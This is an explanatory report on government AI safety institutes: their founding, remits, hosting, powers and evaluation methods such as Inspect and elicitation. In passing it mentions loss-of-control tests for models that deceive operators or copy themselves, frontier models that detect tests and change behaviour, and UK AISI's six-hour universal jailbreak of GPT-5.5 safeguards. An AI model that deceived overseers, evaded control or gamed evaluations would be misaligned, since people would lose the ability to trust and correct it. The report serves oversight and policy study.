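# What government AI safety institutes are for: research, outside engagement and international capacity building

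## What an AI safety institute is and the three things it is asked to do

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI systems. The United Kingdom opened the first in November 2023, and the United States and Japan followed within four months. Less than a year later, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, counted seven jurisdictions with such a body, some under other names. Singapore used its existing Digital Trust Centre, and the European Union used part of its AI Office. The institutes employ researchers, and most cannot order companies to do anything. Their three objectives are to research advanced AI, to work with industry, universities and the rest of government, and to help other countries gain the same abilities, which is called capacity building.

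### Frontier models, evaluations and testing before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and hold a conversation, so its developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with it. The boundary of the frontier moves as new models come out, and people disagree about where it lies. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's founding document for the British institute, acknowledges both points. It also includes narrow AI, which performs one specific task, in the institute's scope if its potential for harm is high.

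An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from, for example, giving instructions for a weapon. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned four kinds of evaluation. Tests of dual-use capabilities measure how much a model would help someone commit cybercrime or work towards a biological or chemical weapon. Tests of societal impact check for biased output, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions. Tests of safety and security consist largely of attempts by people or programs to get round a system's safeguards. Tests for loss of control check for abilities that would let a system escape supervision, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself without help.

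The department stated that the institute would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. Part of the reason is that tests can miss things a model is able to do. If testers get a model to write a working attack program, they have shown that it can, but if they fail, the model may be incapable or they may not have found the right way to prompt it. A low score therefore doesn't establish the limit of what a model can do, and the department included this tendency to underestimate models in the institute's list of research topics.

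Pre-deployment testing evaluates a model before its release, while the developer can still fix what the testers find. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the British institute (UK AISI) with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way, using access that companies grant voluntarily.

### Why governments wanted their own testers

In 2023, the companies that built the most advanced AI models did most of the testing themselves. They followed no common standard of quality, they were under commercial pressure, and nobody outside could verify their results. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology concluded that someone without that pressure should test the models too.

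That argument supports any independent tester, including charities and universities. The case for a government tester in particular rests on access to secret information. To judge whether a model would help somebody make a chemical weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard and which are already public, and governments do not share that knowledge with outsiders. Variengien and Martinet (2024) make the same case in *AI Safety Institutes*. Araujo and colleagues add that a company that refuses a government body access risks stricter rules later, so a state institute can probably negotiate access that a charity cannot.

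Governments also needed technical expertise of their own. The British ministry expected the country's AI rules to develop, and held that officials could not write good ones without understanding the technology better. An institute would give them colleagues who had worked with the models. It could also act as a go-between, since competition law and concerns about intellectual property keep AI companies from sharing their findings with one another, and in 2023 they had no clear channel for sharing them with the government either. But few people are able to do this work. Variengien and Martinet point out that a public body has to compete for them with richly funded companies, and that some countries lack both the money and the expertise to evaluate the latest systems.

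### From a taskforce to three institutes

The British institute grew out of a smaller team. In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. A foundation model is a large general model that others adapt to many uses. In September the government renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce. The prime minister announced a permanent institute on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee. The institute opened on 2 November, at the end of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, its partners on that day included the United States, Singapore and the company Google DeepMind.

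The taskforce's job narrowed when it became an institute. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that safety research and evaluations went to the institute, while the ministry kept the work of finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities. The UK AI Safety Institute had two dozen researchers in February 2024, when it published *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. It was renamed the UK AI Security Institute in February 2025 and now reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

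The American institute resulted from an executive order that President Joe Biden issued in October 2023. According to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024), it was meant to support the duties the order gave the Department of Commerce. It was housed in the department's measurement and standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and started with about $10 million and a dozen staff. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and may since have changed its name again. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) lists a partner called the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence". That name would match the federal government's switch to the term "super intelligence", which Terrill (2026) covers in *What AI’s rebrand to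 ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

In 2023 Japan led the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 countries' work on principles for AI developers. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced an AI safety institute that December. It opened on 14 February 2024, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024), and its secretariat is in a public agency for information technology. Japan's institute is closer to a meeting place than to the research team Britain had built, with 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations taking part (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026).

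### The first wave

Araujo and colleagues call these three bodies the first wave because the British process that led up to the Bletchley summit heavily influenced all of them. They define the type by four shared features. The institutes are technical, with AI specialists at their core. They are governmental, which gives them public money, authority and sometimes sensitive information from other agencies. They focus on the safety of advanced AI, not on AI policy as a whole. They have no regulatory powers, so they cannot demand access to a model, forbid a release or impose a fine.

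The EU's AI Office has a unit for AI safety, evaluates general-purpose models and represents the EU at meetings of the institutes. But it also enforces the EU's AI Act, and it can request information from the companies that provide models and apply sanctions. Because of these regulatory powers, Araujo and colleagues treat it as a contemporary of the first wave of institutes rather than a member.

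The Japan AI Safety Institute said in its 2024 presentation that it "is not an R&D organization", so the word "technical" fits it poorly if that means doing original technical work. Its 2025 status report defined AI safety to include fairness, privacy and transparency, which goes well beyond the dangers of frontier models. The British institute's founding document also included bias and discrimination. The focus on safety therefore separates an institute from a general ministry of AI, but it does not determine which harms the institute studies.

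The institutes have gone without regulatory powers for longer than some expected. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that after three years, UK AISI still cannot legally compel a company to share a model. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

### One activity for each objective

Research includes testing models, studying safeguards and developing better ways to test. In a recent example, the UK AI Security Institute evaluated the cyber capabilities of leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models, which people can use only through the developer. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. When a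 closed model shows a dangerous ability, governments therefore have roughly four to seven months' warning before the same ability is available in an open model, which its developer cannot withdraw.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's working group on AI safety evaluation is an example of outside engagement. Its members come mainly from the private sector and share how they use AI and the problems they have met. Subgroups deal with healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (checking a product against a standard). The institute expects society to accept AI more readily when experts in a field present the guidelines and evaluation results for that field.

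Capacity building means helping another country gain the people, tools, model access and authority to evaluate AI on its own. Variengien and Martinet report a small example in the partnership between Britain and Canada, which includes sharing the computing resources an institute needs to run large tests. They see a greater need in developing countries and suggest lending experts and sharing technical tools.

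### What governments wrote down

The table compares the three objectives with what governments asked for, using the founding texts of the first wave of institutes and the stated goals of a newer one, Australia's AI Safety Institute.

| Institute | Research | Outside engagement | Capacity building abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, November 2023 | Evaluate advanced systems; drive foundational safety research | Exchange information with policymakers, companies, academia and the public | Not named; share findings with other countries |
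| US, May 2024 | Advance the science of AI safety | Spread safety practices; support institutions, communities and coordination | Not named |
| Japan, June 2024 | Conduct surveys, examine evaluation methods, create standards | Serve as a hub for industry and academia | Not named; collaborate with related bodies |
| Australia, 2026 | Analyse and test new models and applications | Support regulators and agencies | Not named; shape international governance in Australia's interests |

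Every row includes research and outside engagement, though with different weights. The British government listed evaluation and foundational research as separate functions because it thought there might be fundamental limits to what evaluations can reveal, so an institute that only ran evaluations would miss risks. Grouping both under "research" hides that distinction, since an institute could spend its whole research budget on testing the next model and still appear to be meeting the objective.

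The United States closely linked spreading good practice to science. In the US Department of Commerce's summary of the strategic vision, beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science. Japan put support for the government first and limited its own research to surveys and examining other people's methods. By July 2026, its secretariat had an evaluation and research team and had dropped the statement that it was not an R&D organisation from its presentation.

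### Where standards belong

Two other ways of dividing the work make standards a separate category. Araujo and colleagues divide it into research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations central to each. Participants in the expert workshop on which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* is based saw the institutes as evaluators of models, developers of standards and coordinators of third parties.

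A standard is a common, repeatable rule or method, such as a way of running a test so that two laboratories get comparable results. Araujo and colleagues distinguish developing a standard, which means identifying good practice and writing it down, from setting one, which means making it a rule that organisations follow and that authorities can often enforce. Developing a standard overlaps heavily with research, because finding out what it should contain is research even if nobody runs an experiment. For example, the US institute's July 2024 draft guidance on the misuse of foundation models covers the main threats, ways to define a threshold of unacceptable risk, and measures against the theft of models.

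Developing standards falls mainly under research, one of the three objectives. Persuading companies to take part and adopt the result is outside engagement. The UK AI Security Institute's plan of October 2026 involves both. The institute wants to work out best practice with developers, in a form that could later inform formal standards, and does not seek to mandate anything. Matching one country's guidance to another's is international work, as when Japan compared its guidelines for business, item by item, with NIST's framework for managing AI risk. Formal standard-setting lies largely outside the institutes. In 2024 Britain was leaving it to a separate AI Standards Hub under the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre.

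The rival scheme has the advantage of separating an institute's descriptions of AI systems from its advice on what to do about them. Its weakness is that it groups domestic AI companies and foreign governments under "cooperation", even though an institute needs the models that companies hold and often has what countries without an institute need.

### Capacity building has a thinner basis

No row of the table lists capacity building as a goal. The closest British passage is a promise to share results, where safe, with other countries where developers will deploy a model. Receiving a result does not give foreign officials the means to check it or produce others. The American goal of supporting "institutions, communities, and coordination" could include building up an institute abroad, but supporting a domestic one would also meet it.

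The idea of capacity building comes mainly from agreements between governments, which word it loosely. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to form what became the Network, the international group of institutes. *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises the forms of collaboration in their statement as coordinating research, sharing resources and information, developing best practice, and exchanging evaluations or developing them jointly. Several of these could build capacity, but the statement introduces them with "may include" and sets no specific goals or mechanisms. Two months later, Variengien and Martinet named capacity building first in their list of what the institutes could do together.

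*The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by Kore and Dhawan, lists a training programme for new institutes in developing regions among the Network's existing projects. Members' own descriptions do not support this. The Japanese institute lists technical workshops, bilateral meetings and meetings of directors, and the Australian institute describes joint testing exercises. It is safer not to count the programme until a member confirms it.

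Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that governments abroad often set up similar bodies with British assistance. The British institute's founding document did not require it to provide this help, and an institute that is short of staff can drop work that isn't among its stated duties. A government that wants capacity building to continue when budgets are tight has to write it into the institute's mandate.

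## Choosing the scope, the host body and the powers

A government that sets up an AI safety institute has to decide which risks the institute will study, which part of the state it will belong to and whether it will have power over companies. The scope comes first because it determines which specialists the institute needs and which other agencies it will overlap with.

### Three ways to set the scope

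The first wave of institutes focused on the safety of advanced models. Araujo and colleagues defend this choice as a division of labour, because other agencies already oversee particular sectors and are better placed to deal with the effects of AI there. Frontier models change so quickly that governments need a dedicated body to keep up with them. A small institute with a few technical tasks can also avoid the slow procedures that governments need to ensure fairness when they allocate budgets or distribute welfare.

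A government can instead define the institute's scope as national security. The institute then studies how AI could help someone build a weapon, break into a network or commit a serious crime. This brings it closer to the defence and intelligence agencies that hold much of the relevant knowledge, and it may appeal to politicians who have little interest in AI safety. The drawbacks are that security findings are harder to publish and that another body has to cover harms such as discrimination.

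The widest remit adds innovation, fairness or the adoption of AI. Araujo and colleagues expected it to attract developing countries, and they cite India, where the debate was largely about health, education and agriculture. That makes sense for a country with no frontier developer, since AI's effects there depend mostly on how people use imported models. But an institute that also promotes AI has a reason to play down a bad test result. According to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the European think tank CFG, bodies with a wide scope have to balance safety against competing aims such as innovation.

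Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a limited expansion of UK AISI's role to support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for other organisations. The institute would help write the requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service would certify the firms that met them. The institute itself would still not certify anything, which fits its founding refusal to declare systems safe. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that even this would need a conscious political decision to widen the mandate. They advise against making the institute a research funder or putting it in charge of AI adoption in public services, because either could overstretch its technical staff. The institute is already a funder, however, and lists more than £15 million in grants.

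### Britain's change from safety to security

When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the British institute in 2023, he said it would explore every risk from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. The government's launch plans included tools for checking training data for bias.

On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Under the plans in the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on subjects including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also assess frontier risks with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

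Kyle explained the change ten days later in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025). He said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. His department would deal with bias elsewhere, including through its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported work on technical and social remedies. The institute would cover chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Loss of control also remained in scope, since Kyle cited a warning in the International AI Safety Report that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He said the institute would test open and closed models from any country.

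Critics objected mainly to what the change left out. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He said the government had earlier committed to tackling a range of harms through the institute, and that it was now unclear whether anyone else would. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a downgrade of ethics. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, like Kyle, defended the change by saying the focus had been on security from the start.

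The founding plans did include bias, so Kyle and Hogarth were wrong about the institute's mandate, though they were closer to the truth about its work. According to Araujo and colleagues, the evaluations it had published by May 2024 covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous agents and ways round safeguards, but not bias. The institute continued to research social effects after it was renamed the UK AI Security Institute, and has since published a study in *Science* of how well conversational AI persuades people.

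Kyle had given an assurance that his department would deal with bias, but in July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigns online safety and disinformation to the culture ministry and the institute to the Cabinet Office, but does not mention bias in AI. A government that removes a harm from an institute's scope should therefore assign responsibility for it, in writing, to a named body.

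The security remit has meanwhile expanded towards emergency planning. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the institute is working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision.

### The American change from safety to standards and innovation

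Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced the American change on 3 June 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he called the new Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". MeriTalk reported that he complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI was to evaluate commercial AI systems, enhance American innovation in them and make sure they remained secure.

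CAISI's new tasks included looking for "malign foreign influence" arising from the use of adversaries' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Lutnick also wanted it to represent American interests abroad against burdensome foreign regulation, which makes it a less obvious partner for a country building an institute to write its own rules.

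The change to the centre's testing was subtler. In its 2024 strategy, the US institute planned to assess "potential and emerging risks" and to work on near-term and long-term problems. Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Demonstrable risks are ones that somebody can already show, so research on whether a future model might escape supervision fits less easily, although the words "such as" leave room for it.

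CAISI remained within NIST, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name, which he welcomed and credited to support from both parties.

Carvao (2025), writing the day after the announcement, also saw a continuing commitment to standards, but found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because CAISI was supposed to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators. A month later he was more critical, describing a shift away from reducing long-term risks and from public accountability, towards innovation, speed and global competition. MacKenzie's reading fits the centre's host and testing role, which did not change, while Carvao's fits the instructions about which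 risks to look for and whose interests to serve.

### Does a narrow remit neglect other harms?

Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute had criticised the emphasis on model evaluations before either renaming. In Araujo and colleagues' summary, they argued that developers can game the tests, that the tests cover bias and fairness poorly, and that examining a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in a particular workplace or service. Some American groups, by contrast, argue that any focus on safety holds back industry in its competition with China, and groups in Europe have raised similar concerns about the EU's AI Act.

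Supporters of a narrow remit reply that it keeps an institute fast and expert. The early institutes' hiring speeds provide some evidence for this. CFG found that within 81 days the British team had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier laboratories. Within 74 days, the US institute had appointed the prominent researcher Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. After 104 days, the EU AI Office, which had by far the widest scope, had neither a head for its safety unit nor a chief scientist. But scope was only one difference between them. The British team also had strong backing from the prime minister, and the EU office had a law to implement.

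The reply is convincing when another agency does the work that the institute leaves out. Araujo and colleagues suggest that an institute publish its priorities in order and explain how it chose them, as NIST did for its work on AI standards. Outsiders could then see which harms the institute has postponed working on. This would not answer the complaint about testing models in isolation, because an institute that studies only cyber attacks can make that mistake too. Whatever its scope, an institute would have to test models in the settings where people use them.

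### Choosing a host

Britain set up its institute as a directorate of a ministry. This arrangement gives an institute direct access to ministers and, in Britain's case, freedom to recruit and work like a "startup within government", as CFG calls it. But the institute moves when ministers reorganise departments. The AI Security Institute's page on the government website lists it under the Cabinet Office, yet in October 2026 its own website still described it as part of the science ministry. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reported that experts were divided over Burnham's changes to technology policy as a whole.

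The move to the Cabinet Office put the institute at the centre of government, where a new AI taskforce also works on the prime minister's strategy. But the Cabinet Office is also responsible for AI adoption across the civil service. Officials who buy AI systems can now get advice from testers in their own department, and those testers may be pressured not to slow purchases. A government that chooses this arrangement should let the institute publish unwelcome results without permission from the people in charge of adoption.

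The United States chose NIST, a standards body with long experience of measurement. NIST is not a regulator, so companies have less to fear from working with it. CAISI can also draw on the AI programmes in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The parent department's priorities still matter, as Lutnick's instruction to enhance American innovation showed. Congress sets NIST's funding each year, which also exposes the centre to short-term politics.

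Japan put its institute's secretariat in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. An existing agency can provide offices, administrators and contacts with industry from the first day. This arrangement suited Japan's institute, which began mainly as a meeting place, better than it would suit one that needed a large research staff quickly.

Singapore's government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute in May 2024. A university centre already has researchers, so it can start work early, and CFG noted that Singapore had soon tested a frontier model by trying to make it misbehave. But university researchers are less likely to have access to the state secrets that some weapons-related tests depend on.

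In January 2025, India announced a hub under the government's IndiaAI Mission, with universities and other partners carrying out the research. This spreads the work across institutions that already employ experts, so the government doesn't have to persuade all those experts to join the civil service. The arrangement is less suitable for testing an unreleased model, because each additional partner is another place from which the developer's secrets could leak. France has a similar arrangement that joins four existing public bodies without creating a new legal entity.

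CFG expected new bodies to be faster and more flexible, and repurposed ones to benefit from established processes and expertise. Its own cases were more mixed. Singapore and the EU both adapted existing institutions, but Singapore produced results early, while the EU office was slow to fill its top technical posts. A government can reasonably use an existing body if it already employs people who can test models. Otherwise, the government will have to recruit them under that body's rules.

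### Overlap with standards bodies and other institutes

Wherever the institute is housed, critics can ask why an existing organisation couldn't do the job. International standards organisations already have expertise and legitimacy, and an institute that writes its own guidance may add bureaucracy and leave nobody clearly responsible. The United Nations represents far more countries than the institutes do. China has pressed for international cooperation on AI to go mainly through the UN, which would also give developing countries a greater say.

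Overlap can happen inside a single agency. In 2024 NIST had a separate programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, which also planned to evaluate models. The British government anticipated this problem in its founding plans, and a document it sent to Parliament committed the institute to working with existing organisations to avoid duplication.

China's experience partly supports the objection, because a standards committee there has done some of the same work without a first-wave institute. In its guidance on generative AI, the committee tells companies to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons. But Araujo and colleagues note that the guidance requires no specific measures against these risks. Someone still has to work out how to measure the risks and what would reduce them, and an institute of technical specialists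 can do that for a standards body.

Traditional international organisations are also often slow. Araujo and colleagues therefore suggest pairing the institutes' expertise with the wider membership of bodies such as the UN, though they acknowledge that this could slow the institutes down. They add that some redundancy is useful, because a second team may catch what the first missed.

That argument weakens as more countries run the same general tests on the same models. Araujo and colleagues propose that newer institutes specialise. Japan and the Netherlands, which have important roles in the chip supply chain, could study the governance of computing power. Countries with many AI researchers, such as Britain and Canada, could concentrate on technical research, and neighbouring small countries could share a regional institute. Specialising can make it harder to share results, however, because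 a research institute may hesitate to send a company's confidential results to a partner that is part of a regulator.

### Adviser or regulator

Most institutes advise rather than regulate. Araujo and colleagues argue that this keeps them out of political disputes and free of the procedures that a regulator needs. It also makes cooperation with companies easier, and the institute can pass its knowledge to a regulator elsewhere in the government. But officials may grow too close to the companies whose goodwill they need, and a voluntary arrangement that seems to be working may reduce support for effective rules. A body that both advised and regulated could write technically better rules, because the people drafting them would have tested the models.

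*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability that helps to separate the two roles. Overseers must be able to observe what an organisation does, require it to justify its conduct and impose consequences. An advisory institute can observe and, if the company cooperates, obtain some justification, but it cannot impose consequences. Rost rates accountability as strong in the US regulation of AI medical devices, where the regulator can order recalls and withdraw a product's authorisation.

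Those devices are mostly narrow systems that reviewers can still assess. Recent frontier models can detect a test and change their behaviour, as Rost also points out. A regulator that relies on a misleading test may allow a dangerous model or ban a harmless one. Enforcement powers therefore do not reduce the need for research on testing.

British ministers have become more open to regulation. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). By August 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was willing to consider mandatory testing before deployment, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Speakers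 at an event in Parliament the next month called for advanced AI to be licensed and for the institute to be established in law, as Figueiredo's *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (2026) reports.

An institute can have a statutory basis without having regulatory power. A law can establish the institute, list its duties and protect its independence without letting it fine anyone. The same law can give enforcement to a separate regulator and require that regulator to consult the institute.

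### What the EU AI Office can enforce

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and both tests models and enforces the AI Act. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

The Commission can now demand documents and information from a provider. If these don't settle whether the provider is complying, or if a model may pose risks on a large scale, the office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can then require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

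Companies can use a code of practice to show that they are meeting their duties. Araujo and colleagues explain that companies that don't follow the code have to prove their compliance by other, more burdensome means. The code therefore has some force even though signing it is voluntary.

CFG argued in 2024 that the double role would make it harder for the office to win companies' trust. It suggested leaving enforcement to the office and giving safety research to a new scientific institution, perhaps modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The argument for combining the roles is that the office can penalise companies that refuse to cooperate, so it doesn't depend on their goodwill. By December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to tell whether companies share less with a tester that can punish them. Few companies want to leave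 the EU market, but if a small country copied the EU's powers, developers might release their models elsewhere.

### The choices compared

The table gives each body's founding arrangements and the main later changes. "Advisory" means that the body has no regulatory powers of its own.

| Jurisdiction | Host | Founding instrument | Scope | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Cabinet Office; science ministry until 2026 | Prime minister's announcement, 2023 | Serious AI risks with security implications, including crime and loss of control | Advisory |
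| US | NIST, Department of Commerce | Set up after an executive order, 2023; reformed by the commerce secretary, 2025 | Demonstrable security risks, adversaries' AI, standards and innovation | Advisory |
| EU | European Commission | Commission decision, 2024; AI Act | The AI market as a whole, including general-purpose models | Information requests, evaluations, corrective measures, fines |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government announcement, 2023; opened 2024 | AI safety, including fairness, privacy and transparency | Advisory |
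| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Government designation, 2024 | Testing, safe model design, checks on AI-made content | Advisory |
| Canada | Federal innovation ministry | Federal budget, 2024 | Safety of advanced AI | Advisory |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Opened 2024; AI Basic Act, in force 2026 | AI safety research and evaluation | Advisory |
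| France | Four public bodies under central coordination | Government announcement, 2025 | Evaluation, national security, support for regulation | Advisory |
| India | IndiaAI Mission with partner institutions | Ministerial announcement, 2025 | Safe and trusted AI suited to Indian conditions | Advisory |
| Australia | Federal industry ministry | Ministerial announcement, 2025 | Testing models and applications, support for regulators | Advisory |
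| Kenya | No dedicated institute when it joined the Network | Network membership, 2024 | Set through the Network's joint work | None as an institute |

Most of these bodies began with an announcement by a minister or head of government. Setting up a body this way is quick and lets its scope change as the technology does, but another announcement can undo the arrangement. Kyle and Lutnick both changed their institutes' priorities by announcement, and Burnham moved the British institute to a different department in his first week in office.

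South Korea opened its institute and later gave it a legal basis. Other governments could also wait to legislate until their institute has had a year or two to find out which work it does well. The law could then specify which harms the institute must cover, its right to publish, and which agency is responsible for the harms it doesn't cover. The institute's staff should remain free to choose the tests, since a list in the statute would soon be out of date.

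## Technical research: testing models and studying safeguards

Whatever scope a government chooses for its institute, the institute has to measure risks in a way officials can use. UK AISI and CAISI have published enough about their methods for readers to follow an evaluation from start to finish. Their 2026 results show how quickly a test can go out of date.

### From a risk to a set of tasks

An institute starts with the risks in its mandate. CAISI has to focus on demonstrable risks, while the UK AI Security Institute also studies abilities that would matter most in more advanced systems, such as doing AI research without help or evading attempts at control.

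The concern that AI could help criminals break into companies is too vague to test, so researchers have to work out what an attacker needs to be able to do, then write tasks that require it. UK AISI has 96 narrow cyber tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software. A model that does well on them has many of the skills needed for an attack, but it may still fail to complete a long operation. The institute therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack.

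Tests in biology and chemistry are less direct, because no institute will let a model make a weapon. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, UK AISI had models answer open-ended questions, write laboratory protocols and work out why experiments had failed. Another approach is an uplift study, in which some people do a task with an AI system and others do it without one. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. Uplift is closer to what a government wants to know than a model's exam score, but measuring it takes longer and needs many volunteers. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for such studies.

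### Comparing the model with people

A score of 60% means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks are. UK AISI sorts its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security can usually solve the easiest ones. Apprentice tasks need one to three years of experience in security, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten.

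Researchers also measure a task's difficulty by how long it would take a human expert. UK AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. Researchers can use the same measure to work out a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability. A model with a two-hour horizon at 80% reliability succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself may need much more or less time.

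### Drawing out the model's full ability

A model's score depends partly on how the testers run it. They can give it software tools, clearer instructions, more attempts or more time. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the search for a set-up that brings out the model's full ability. UK AISI published a protocol for elicitation in 2025.

Testers measure a model's working budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and writes. In 2026 the AI Security Institute showed that raising this budget changes how capable a model appears in tests, how difficult a task it can solve and how fast frontier models seem to improve. A published score therefore applies only to the budget used in the test, and a well-funded attacker may afford a larger one.

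The testers also ask the developer to switch off the model's safeguards, because the model's refusal to do a task could otherwise look like a lack of ability. Researchers test the safeguards separately by trying to get round them.

### Scoring and uncertainty

A program can score tasks that have a single right answer. A human expert or another AI model has to grade open-ended answers, and grading models make mistakes. UK AISI has developed a statistical method for checking how reliable such graders are. Researchers also read transcripts, the records of what an agent did at each step. They may find that a model failed because a tool broke, or that it succeeded without using the skill they wanted to measure.

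Testing a model five times on each of 70 tasks produces 350 results, but they are not independent, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. Treating them as independent makes the margin of error too small. UK AISI's statistical framework, HiBayES, accounts for this by modelling the structure of the data, including which attempts belong to the same task. NIST argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their analysis. UK AISI has also released optstop, a tool that saves computing power by continuing tests where the uncertainty is high and stopping them where the estimate is good enough.

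### Sending the findings to people who can act on them

A developer can repair a safeguard if it learns of a weakness in time. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, its researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that bypassed the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI then updated its safety system several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. An institute should therefore reserve time for a retest when it agrees the schedule with a developer.

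Government departments can warn the people a model might harm, even though they can't repair the model. For example, UK AISI shares its cyber results with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on their defences.

### What Inspect does

UK AISI built Inspect, software to run and score evaluations, and released it as open source in April 2024. Evaluators can use it to write prompts, give a model tools, hold a conversation over many turns and have another model grade the answers.

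UK AISI has since added to Inspect. The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit helps testers run agents inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep their actions away from real systems. Inspect Scout analyses transcripts, and Inspect Evals is a collection of dozens of ready-made tests. In June 2026, the institute began releasing more of the software behind its own evaluations.

Shared software such as Inspect makes it easier for a university or a new institute to repeat a test and find mistakes in it, and saves them from building the same tools. Researchers still have to judge which risks matter and whether a task represents the risk well. Two teams that run the same test in Inspect can get different scores if they give the model different budgets.

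### The Trends Report and how fast it aged

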